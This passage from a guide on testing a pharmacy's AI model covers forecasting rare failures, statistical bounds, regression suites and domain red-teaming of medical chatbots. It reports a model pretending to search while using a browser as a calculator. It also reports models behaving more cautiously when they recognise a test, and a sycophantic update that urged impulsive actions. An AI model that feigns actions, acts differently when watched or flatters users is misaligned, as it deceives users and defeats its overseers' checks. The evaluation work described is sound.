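Predicting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and a smaller part to changes in what users asked. For the pharmacy, an error of that size would turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure.

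Deployers can copy the method, within limits. OpenAI left out traffic from business customers and from applications built on its models, so its error figures may not hold for a shop's assistant. Before its first launch, the pharmacy has no assistant conversations to replay, only emails to its pharmacists and transcripts of chats with human staff, and people may write differently to a machine. Such stand-in data can still be useful. When Williams and colleagues replaced their recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A small pilot would be a better source for the pharmacy, because its users would be asking the real assistant.

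### Tests that look like tests

A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, so starting from real messages largely removes the cues.

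A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's answers. Garg and colleagues began some requests with a note stating that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. A weaker note, which mentioned only that an AI safety team reviewed the logs, raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points compared with a note about ordinary logging. An artificial-looking test case is a less direct cue than a note announcing the test, so its effect is probably smaller.

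Other evidence is mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that one open model refused more often when its written reasoning mentioned a test, but this is a correlation and it varied from prompt to prompt. Garg and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which found that awareness of being tested had a limited effect on behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it. Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, a deployer can't settle the matter by searching the model's reasoning for the word "test".

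These experiments measured refusals rather than wrong doses, but tests would still probably make the assistant look safer than it is, because a model that is more cautious in tests might ask for a child's age more often than it does with real parents. If the assistant made half as many mistakes in tests as in real use, 30,000 clean tests would support a bound of only 1 in 5,000. The pharmacy can run a simple check by mixing its test cases with real customer messages and asking a language model to pick out the tests. If the model can do this easily, the test cases need rewriting.

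### Learning more from fewer tests

Several methods reduce the number of tests, and each replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

The simplest way to need fewer tests is to skip conversations that can't fail. Suppose only a tenth of the pharmacy's conversations concern doses, and the rest are about deliveries and opening hours. To keep wrong doses below 1 in 10,000 of all conversations, the assistant has to keep them below 1 in 1,000 of the dosage conversations. Showing this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure and 150 hours of reading. The smaller number is enough only if the pharmacy has the right figure for the share of dosage conversations and the assistant never volunteers a dose in the others.

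#### Testing risky inputs more heavily

Testers can also include more of the questions they worry about and reweight the results afterwards. Suppose two-product questions make up a fifth of dosage conversations and the pharmacy makes them half of its 3,000 tests. Each failure on a two-product question then counts as 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 of a failure, and each failure on any other question counts as 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted total divided by 3,000 is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate. If the assistant fails on 1 in 40 two-product questions, the staff would expect to see about 37 of these failures instead of 15, which gives them more examples to work from when they repair the fault.

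If all 3,000 tests pass, however, the heavier sampling makes the bound worse. One-product conversations make up four-fifths of dosage conversations, and their 1,500 tests show only that their failure rate is below 1 in 500, so the overall rate could be as high as 1.6 in 1,000. A random sample of the same size would have given a bound of 1 in 1,000. When no test fails, testing risky inputs more heavily lowers the bound only if the pharmacy has separate grounds for believing that the other inputs are safe.

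Reweighting also requires knowing how often each kind of question comes up in real use. Li and colleagues let testers choose questions as they go, but only if the ratio of a question's frequency in real use to its frequency in the tests is known and bounded. Reweighting can't correct for questions that the staff never ask.

#### Counting earlier evidence

The pharmacy may know something about its assistant before testing starts. Suppose pharmacists read 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and found no wrong doses, and the new version differs only in the wording of its greeting. The staff might count each old conversation as half a new one, which gives them the equivalent of 10,000 clean tests and leaves 20,000 of the 30,000 to run. In Bayesian statistics, the starting belief is called a prior, and the new results update it.

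*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this approach and criticises relying on 95% upper bounds. These bounds are meant to be cautious, but they can mislead when someone uses them in a further calculation. After 300 clean tests, a manager who treated the bound of 0.99% as a forecast would expect 9,900 wrong doses a month and might shut down an assistant that is safer than the telephone line it replaced. Standard priors that are meant to be neutral don't solve this, because they give different bounds. For the same 300 tests, a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives 0.99%, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.64%.

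An informative prior is only as good as the judgement behind it. The 20,000 old conversations don't show that "half" is the right discount, and a team that wants to launch can easily argue for a more favourable one. The pharmacy should choose the prior before it sees the results and publish the answer with and without it.

#### Extrapolating from near-failures

Even when a question gets a safe answer, testers can estimate its chance of getting a dangerous one, which may be 1 in 200 runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the question's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate it for a few hundred questions, fit a straight line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend the line to predict the highest probability among many thousands of questions.

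The forecast uses the statistics of extreme values, which engineers also use to predict floods. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst question, −log(p) should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 pharmacy questions fails in 0.1% of runs and the worst of 1,000 fails in 1%. Then −log(p) has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or two-thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 questions would fail in about 5% of runs, and the worst of a million in about 26%. Nobody has yet seen a question that fails so often, but the forecast gives the staff a reason to look for one.

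Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When a single success could be a disaster, a forecast within a factor of ten may be useful. But the pharmacy couldn't use it to distinguish a rate of 0.5 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000.

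The method rests on two assumptions. The test questions have to come from the same source as the real ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. The line also has to stay straight beyond the data, which they checked only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. Grading is another difficulty. Running 1,000 questions 100 times each produces 100,000 replies, which would take 5,000 hours to read at three minutes each. An LLM judge with a false-flag rate of 1% could make harmless questions appear to fail in about 1% of runs, so the forecast would reflect the judge's mistakes rather than the model's failures.

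Later work estimates the probability of a failure in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score how severe each reply is, keep a fixed share of the worst, such as a tenth, and generate new prompts similar to the ones that produced them. They repeat this until they reach the failure. If that takes three rounds of keeping a tenth, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 replies to get an estimate. They studied replies that run on too long or repeat themselves, which are easy to score. The pharmacy could perhaps score how far a dose is from the permitted range, but there is no obvious way to score a missing warning by degree.

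The larger problem is that Eshra and colleagues build their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of word fragments. They warn against treating the probabilities they report for those prompts as rates in real use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs even fewer tests. It alters a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to match the original model. It can estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain repetition needs. But it covers only one question at a time and requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer who rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

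Developers have far more data but face the same limits. OpenAI used automated graders to analyse about 1.3 million conversations and still doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### What 300 clean tests can do

Small test sets are still useful because many faults in new applications are common. The coffee company's agent and the early version of GOV.UK Chat both fell short in far more than 1% of cases. In the coding records that Li and colleagues used, an automatic judge had given low scores to 1,033 of 5,001 sessions.

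A few dozen cases are enough to expose faults like these. If a fault affects 10% of conversations, 30 random tests have a 96% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 5%, the chance is 79%, and 300 tests will almost certainly include one. If 300 tests show no failures, the deployer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1%, provided the cases are independent and drawn from the right kind of input, and the graders can recognise a wrong dose. For the pharmacy, that limit is 10,000 wrong doses a month, and establishing it takes 15 hours of a pharmacist's time.

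Each tenfold improvement in the bound after that takes ten times as long: 150 hours for 0.1% and 1,500 hours for 0.01%. The managers can base the size of the launch on how many clean tests they have. A pilot of 1,000 conversations would produce about 10 wrong doses if the true rate equaled the bound from 300 clean tests, and about one if it equaled the bound from 3,000.

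## Regression test suites

The pharmacy's staff can't read 30,000 conversations every time they change the assistant. To catch regressions, they can run a fixed collection of test cases, called a regression suite, on the old version and the new one. They can then find out the same day if the assistant has gone back to quoting adult doses for children, though the suite won't give them a failure rate.

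### Collecting the cases

The first cases come from the requirements, so the pharmacists can turn every ruling in their rubric into a case: the four-year-old who has already had a cold remedy, the customer who gives no age, the child who has swallowed half a bottle of medicine. Each case holds the conversation so far, the leaflet that applies and a rule for judging the reply, such as "must ask the patient's age before giving a dose". A rule works better than a reference answer because many differently worded replies can be right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends comparing versions in the same way, by looking for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and ignoring changes in wording.

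Most later cases come from failures. When a customer reports a wrong dose, staff remove the personal details, record the correct ruling and add the conversation to the suite before anyone attempts a repair. They should check the report first. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* warns that a programmer may dismiss a security alert because it was wrong or because she has already replaced the leaked password, and the two look alike in the records. Similarly, "resolved" in the pharmacy's complaint files could mean that a pharmacist corrected the dose or that the customer stopped replying.

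If staff add only the reported conversation to the test suite, they may fix the failure only for that wording. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that collects similar cases around each failure. They first interviewed five practitioners, whose test sets were often informal lists in shared documents. One team settled its prompt after three developers tried about 100 queries in total, and another practitioner said that full human review was practical only about once a month.

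The tool uses a language model to read the current prompt and write inputs that the application is likely to handle badly. The user marks a wrong reply and gives a reason. The tool generates three similar inputs, and the user labels those too, which shows whether the reason applies to other cases. The tool then suggests a change to the prompt and runs the revised prompt on every case collected so far.

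Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists used both this tool and a plain prompt editor, for up to ten minutes each, to write moderation rules for a student forum and a restaurant review site. They collected an average of 14.2 test cases with the tool and 7.9 with the editor, and 52% of the cases exposed a failure at some point with the tool, compared with 27% with the editor. Their final prompts from the tool also agreed better with their own judgements of 20 real comments they had not seen while writing, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.56 for the editor. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false flags. The editor lacked both the tool's suggested prompt changes and its generated cases, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from a growing test set and how much from help with the writing. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether people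 would maintain such a set for months.

A regression suite needs a held-out set, like Lee and Kahng's 20 unseen comments. Otherwise, as with the labelled conversations for the LLM judge, whoever edits the prompt will fit it to the cases they can see. The pharmacy could hide 50 of its 200 cases and run them only before a release. If 98% of the visible cases pass but only 80% of the hidden ones do, the prompt is fitted too closely to the visible cases. Once somebody has read a hidden case's failure and edited the prompt in response, that case belongs with the visible ones, and staff should write a new one to replace it.

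Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change, and recommends keeping them under version control with the prompts. The expected answers also need updating. If a leaflet's minimum interval between doses changes from four hours to six, a case with the old rule will fail every correct reply. The pharmacy should therefore record the leaflet's version with each case and review the affected cases whenever a leaflet changes. After editing the suite, staff have to run the old assistant on it again so that the old and new assistants are compared on the same test.

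### Running the suite and stopping a release

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists the changes that should trigger a run: a new model or developer, a new prompt template or search ranking, and a major update to the documents. A change to an agent's tools should trigger one too. If the pharmacy changes how its assistant looks up repeat prescriptions, the replies may change even though the prompt and model stay the same.

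GitHub describes using this routine for its secret scanning service, which looks for passwords and keys that programmers have accidentally left in their code. Many alerts are false, so a team added a language model to remove them. Removing a false alert saves a programmer some time, but removing a true one can leave a working password exposed. The team therefore aimed to cut false alerts while keeping recall, the share of real secrets that still raise an alert, within a range fixed in advance. The team would not advance a version whose recall fell outside that range, however many false alerts it removed. The pharmacy could do the same, aiming to reduce needless refusals while keeping wrong doses within a limit set in advance.

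GitHub's team reran the evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the inputs or the surrounding code, and recorded the version of each. The team changed one major thing at a time. If the pharmacy changed its model and prompt in the same week and wrong doses then became more common, staff would not know which change to undo. GitHub tested a new prompt and a new model separately, then together, because two changes that are harmless alone may cause problems when combined.

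GitHub reports 95% fewer false alerts on its offline dataset, with recall inside the permitted range. It did not publish the size of the dataset or the width of the range, so outsiders can't judge how small a loss of recall the test would have caught. GitHub treats the result as grounds for a controlled trial with real users, not as proof of how the system would behave there.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a separate threshold for each kind of risk, so that a gain in one category can't hide a loss in another. In their example, a new version of a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of the database tasks, produce correctly formatted output every time and commit no security violations. Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. Requiring 100% also causes trouble when the same model can pass a case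 in one run and fail it in the next.

### Prompt changes that help one task and hurt another

Commey tested whether general-purpose improvements to a prompt improve results on every task. The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format called JSON, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Each case ran once under each of five versions of the prompt. Simple programs checked the replies, and a case passed only if it passed every check.

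| Cases passed out of 30 | Baseline | Short added wrapper | Generic rules added | Full new system prompt | Guidance that protects the task's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
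| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its document score from 26 to 9, a drop far too large to be due to chance. A team that tested only extraction would have shipped that prompt. Commey also counts Llama's fall from 19 to 16 on documents as a decline, but that drop could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals around the two scores (46% to 78% and 36% to 70%) mostly overlap.

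The extraction gains look large partly because the baseline prompt was weak and the models often wrapped the data in extra text. The document checks searched for citation marks and expected words, so they may have failed some correct replies. One person wrote the prompts, cases and checks. Larger models may also react less strongly. Still, Commey claims only that prompt changes need testing task by task, and the results are enough to support that.

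Regression tests can miss drops in quality even at large companies that develop their own models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the company's programming assistant. In April 2026, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and set a tighter limit on text between actions. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one by one, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it, and now runs a broad suite on each model for every system prompt change.

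### Changes the deployer didn't make

A deployer who rents a model over the internet needs to run its suite even when its staff haven't changed the application, because the developer can change the model. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at programming, since code also won't run as it stands if the model starts adding an explanation around it. Either change would break a product whose software expects only code.

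Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, used toxic comment detection as a case study and found that updates to a rented model could reduce performance and change which prompt worked best. They argued that ordinary regression testing needs rethinking for such models. A programmer testing a tax calculator knows the one right answer and gets the same output every time. The pharmacy has many acceptable replies to each question, a prompt that may stop working after small changes, and a model whose output varies from run to run.

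The model behind a product can also change while the name stays the same. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please, so that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. A pharmacy assistant that became this agreeable might stop objecting when a customer decides to double his dose.

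Many developers also offer dated versions of their models that they don't intentionally change. Using one protects a deployer from most planned changes until the developer retires it, but not from faults in the developer's systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in August and September 2025. One initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the deterioration users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy.

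The pharmacy's suite might also have missed the misrouting. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a run of 200 cases would include one or two of them, and the replies might still pass. At 16%, about 32 cases would be misrouted, and a daily run would have a good chance of showing the problem. The risk also depended on where a deployer bought the model, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

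In 2026, Chishti and colleagues tried to observe such changes from the outside by running 25 programming prompts, three to five times each, through seven Claude models and checking the results partly by hand. Switching models broke some tasks. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suspect the developer silently changed something. With so few runs, ordinary variation is just as plausible, and they concede that outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a silent change.

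### Telling a regression from chance

Suppose the pharmacy has 200 cases and the assistant passes each one 99% of the time. All 200 will pass in only 13% of runs (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). If staff demand a perfect score, they will block an unchanged assistant 87% of the time and will soon start ignoring the result. An LLM judge that wrongly flags 1% of good replies would cause the same problem, even if every reply were good.

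The staff could allow a few failures and block a release only when six or more of the 200 cases fail. An assistant this reliable fails that many in under 2% of runs, so the rule would rarely cause a false alarm. But if the cold-remedy case breaks completely and nothing else changes, the total will usually stay below six and the release will go ahead. The total can reveal a general decline, but the staff also have to look at individual cases.

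Detecting a general decline takes more cases than most suites have. Suppose the true pass rate falls from 95% to 92%, and the staff test each version on its own random set of cases. They want an 80% chance of noticing the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of cases per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

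where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.92, n is about 1,055 per version. A suite of 200 would usually miss this fall, although it means that 60% more cases fail.

Running the same cases through both versions makes a drop in quality easier to detect. Suppose the old version passes 285 of 300 cases (95%) and the new one passes 276 (92%). If these were two separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 14% of the time. But because the cases are the same, the staff can see that 12 that used to pass now fail, and three that used to fail now pass. If the change had made no difference, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. If cases switched in the same proportions, the staff would need about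 430 cases for their 80% chance of noticing the drop, which means grading 860 replies instead of 2,110.

The saving in test cases depends on the two versions failing mostly on the same cases. If their failures are unrelated, the staff need over 1,000 cases again. Random variation also makes the versions fail on different cases. A case that passes 90% of the time under both versions will appear to break in 9% of comparisons and to recover in another 9%, and these false changes can hide the real ones.

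### Running each case several times

Testers can deal with random variation by running each case more than once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured this variation by running 15 models five times on each task they used from two public test sets. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test set has 165 tasks for a general assistant. The other simulates airline customer service, and the group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

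Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task:

consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with the same 80% success rate can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20 scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a true score of 0.36. Five runs are too few to measure the score exactly, and they tend to overestimate it for an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

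In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers explain that when failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, staff can identify those tasks and deal with them. If the pharmacy's assistant always went wrong on questions about two products, the pharmacy could send those questions to a pharmacist. If it failed at random, the pharmacy would not know which conversations to divert.

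Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and the agent's ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely present on the general tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Many models coped well when a tool broke but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The variation persisted even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it, so a deployer can't count on a setting to remove it. The study used only two test sets, each with one way of connecting the model to its tools, so the pharmacy's assistant could be steadier or more erratic than the agents tested. Still, a newer model with a higher average score may not be more consistent.

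Rerunning a failed case once and accepting a pass hides intermittent faults. A case that has started to fail half the time would still get through 75% of the time. A better plan for the pharmacy is to run its 30 most dangerous cases ten times each, for 300 replies in total. One failure sends a case to a pharmacist, and two failures on the same case block the release. If every case still passes 99% of the time, an unchanged assistant gets through this check about 88% of the time. The check blocks a release 99% of the time when one case's pass rate has dropped to 50%, but only 62% of the time when it has dropped to 80%. The other 170 cases can run once on each version, and staff can compare how many newly fail with how many newly pass.

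### Why a passing suite is not a failure rate

Suppose the assistant gives 500 wrong doses a month, and customers report 20 of them. Staff add those 20 cases to the suite and fix their causes, which also prevents 130 similar failures that nobody reported. Every case in the suite now passes, but the assistant still gives 350 wrong doses a month, three and a half times the tolerance, and the suite includes none of them.

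Each case was in the suite because the assistant had once failed it, and staff then changed the assistant until it passed. Choosing past failures makes the suite harder than everyday use, but fixing the assistant on those cases makes its results look better than they would in everyday use. Nobody can work out how far the two effects cancel, so passing 300 suite cases doesn't give the pharmacy the bound on the failure rate that it could calculate from 300 random conversations without a failure. Prompts chosen for past misbehaviour were poor predictors in OpenAI's replay study too.

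Some cases will pass even if the repair did nothing. Suppose 40 of the reported conversations each go wrong only one time in ten. If staff make a useless change and run each case once, about 36 of the 40 will pass, and the change will look like a success. Staff should first run each reported case repeatedly on the old version to see how often it fails. For a one-in-ten fault, 22 runs give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

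A regression suite doesn't cover new kinds of failure until someone encounters them. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change to its programming assistant that was meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an idle hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the company's own daily use all failed to catch the bug, and engineers then took more than a week to find the cause. The pharmacy's assistant might fail in a similar way if a customer leaves the chat window open overnight and asks in the morning whether it is time for the next dose. Staff can add that conversation to the suite now, but they probably wouldn't think of it until it had gone wrong for someone.

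## Domain red-teaming

Red-teamers try to provoke kinds of failure that a regression suite doesn't cover, so that staff can fix them before customers encounter them. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s when modelling Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists also adopted the term, which now refers to many different tests of language models.

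A red-teamer tries to make the application fail and changes tactics after each reply, whereas a regression suite replays fixed conversations. In a user test, people try to complete a task, such as ordering a repeat prescription, while staff watch where they get stuck. Security testers look for ways to break into a system, and might try to make the pharmacy's assistant reveal another customer's prescriptions.

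A NIST pilot called ARIA applied three kinds of testing to the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which helped people discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. For the meal planners, the fixed test was a script of eight prompts, while ordinary users planned a meal around their own diet. NIST told the red-teamers to get a recipe containing an ingredient the user had ruled out, or to make the application withhold food information it should have given (NIST, 2025). The pharmacy should give its red-teamers a similar choice, since it also counts unnecessary refusals.

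In domain red-teaming, the testers know the field well enough to recognise harm that a general tester would miss. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper et al., 2025) describes a workshop where one group asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about surgery for a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain and pain shooting down the back of her leg. The model recommended a knee replacement. This sounds sensible to a layperson, but the group noted that she probably had sciatica or another condition that a new knee would not cure.

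Domain testers usually play honest users. Balazadeh and colleagues assumed that clinicians who use a language model want to help their patients, so the testers asked realistic questions and looked for harmful answers. For the pharmacy, a tester might play a tired parent who has lost the medicine's leaflet. The pharmacy also has to test for hostile customers, but most wrong doses will probably go to people who asked in good faith.

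### An exercise at the pharmacy

The staff start by listing threats, the harms they want the testers to look for. Examples are two products that contain the same painkiller and a misspelt medicine name. In the workshop, a model read "metamorphosia", a misspelling of a medical term for distorted vision, as "metamorphosis" and explained how caterpillars turn into butterflies. The list should also include customers who press for more than the permitted dose and questions that the assistant wrongly refuses.

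Other fields need different lists of harms. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) sorts 989 prompts into 34 types of harm, such as insider trading, insurance fraud and discriminatory lending, with 28 to 31 prompts for each. Most of these types concern people who want help with a crime, so a bank that copied the list would still need to add cases where honest customers get bad advice.

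Next, the staff choose the testers. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Stanford University with at least one clinician and one computer scientist at every table. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically awkward cases, while the technical participants knew how to test a model's limits. The pharmacy could pair six pharmacists with six people who know how the assistant works or how customers talk. The people who wrote the system prompt can join, but shouldn't be the only testers, because they will tend to ask the questions they planned for.

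The instructions have to direct the search but leave room for surprises. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with little time kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce and left the others unexplored. The pharmacy could give each pair 40 minutes on each of three threats, then an hour to try whatever they like. Balazadeh and colleagues asked the clinicians to describe their normal work first, then think of prompts that would fit into it. The pharmacists could start with the questions they hear at the counter.

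Suppose the six pairs hold 200 conversations over two days. When the application gives a wrong dose, the pair changes one detail at a time, such as the child's age or the order in which the parent mentions the two products, to learn what triggers the error. The staff save every conversation, including the harmless ones, and record how long each attempt took. On NIST's form, red-teamers report how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded, and rate the effort a success required from 1 to 5.

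Two pharmacists who did not hold the conversation then grade it with the rubric. The tester shouldn't grade it alone, because someone who has spent half an hour trying to produce a failure may be quick to see one. The graders need checking too. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that one of three physicians called 87.8% of responses unsafe in one set, after calling 5.8% unsafe in another. The physician had used almost identical explanations for 79 of 90 items, so the researchers threw out that set of ratings.

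How often graders agree depends on how failure is defined. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed language models for unsuitable emergency care, and two clinicians judged whether the model had given in. Their agreement over 95 conversations was nearly perfect (kappa 0.936). *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports 0.77 on a similar chance-corrected scale for three clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), simulated caregivers preferred an inferior treatment, and two medical trainees looked for the first inappropriate reply in each of 60 conversations. They disagreed on 13, and in 11 of those only one trainee found any inappropriate reply. Whether a model "gave in" is easier to judge than whether care was "inappropriate", so the pharmacy should write its rubric in terms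 of what the customer would end up taking.

After grading, the staff rank the failures by severity. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* reviewed 300 answers about nerve pain in diabetes and classified 28 as unsafe or potentially unsafe, of which it rated 10 minor, 12 moderate and 6 major. The pharmacy could call a wrong dose major if the customer might need hospital treatment. The staff deal with major failures first, even when the conversation that produced them seems unlikely, because testers are poor judges of how often customers will use the same words.

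Staff should rerun each failure before fixing it, as with customers' reports. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their participants' prompts two to four months later, only 27 of 37 attempts on the model that originally failed reproduced the fault.

After the repair, the staff rerun the original conversation several times, along with new variants written by someone who hasn't seen the repair. They also rerun some ordinary questions about the same medicines to check that the assistant doesn't now refuse to answer them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends turning selected findings into reproducible cases for the permanent test suites. The next exercise can then focus on new problems.

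### What published exercises found

The Stanford exercise is among the best documented. Eighty clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote prompts for ChatGPT based on realistic medical work, and the organisers told them not to add hostile commands that would never occur in a hospital. Chang and colleagues ran the 376 prompts on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o, collecting 1,504 responses in total.

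Six medical students graded the responses. Two reviewed each one, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 303 responses, or 20.1%, inappropriate because of a safety risk, a breach of privacy, a factual error or bias. Chang and colleagues do not report how often the first two graders disagreed, so readers can't tell how reliable the 20.1% figure is.

The newer versions did better overall than GPT-3.5, the oldest, but on 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 responded acceptably and at least one newer version did not. The graders also counted some refusals as failures, such as GPT-4's refusal to suggest an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman.

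Balazadeh and colleagues ran a smaller workshop. Its 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, worked in 12 groups for about two hours and reported 32 prompts that produced a potentially harmful answer. In one case, a clinician uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled "before" and "after" surgery, and GPT-4o described how much straighter the spine had become. The organisers state that their data cannot show how common harmful answers are, because they asked for failures and did not collect acceptable answers.

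The US military ran a larger exercise in autumn 2024. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the organisation Humane Intelligence conducted it for two planned uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that over 200 people, including clinicians and health care analysts, compared three popular models and produced over 800 findings of possible biases and weaknesses. This total can't be compared with Stanford's 303 without the number of attempts in each exercise and a shared definition of a finding.

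All three exercises tested general models, mostly without the retrieved documents and filters that a deployer would add. The models are also old. The results are good evidence that clinicians can find medical errors in an afternoon, but they are little help in estimating how often a particular hospital's or pharmacy's application will make one.

### Why the share of successful attempts is not a failure rate

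Suppose 40 of the pharmacy's 200 red-team conversations contain a wrong dose, a success rate of 20%. During the following month, customers have a million conversations with the same assistant, and 1,000 of them contain a wrong dose, a failure rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be correct, because the testers and the customers asked about different things:

| Kind of conversation | Chance of a wrong dose | Red-team conversations | Wrong doses found | Customer conversations | Wrong doses given |
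|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products that share an ingredient | 25% | 160 | 40 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Other dosage questions | 0.1% | 40 | 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
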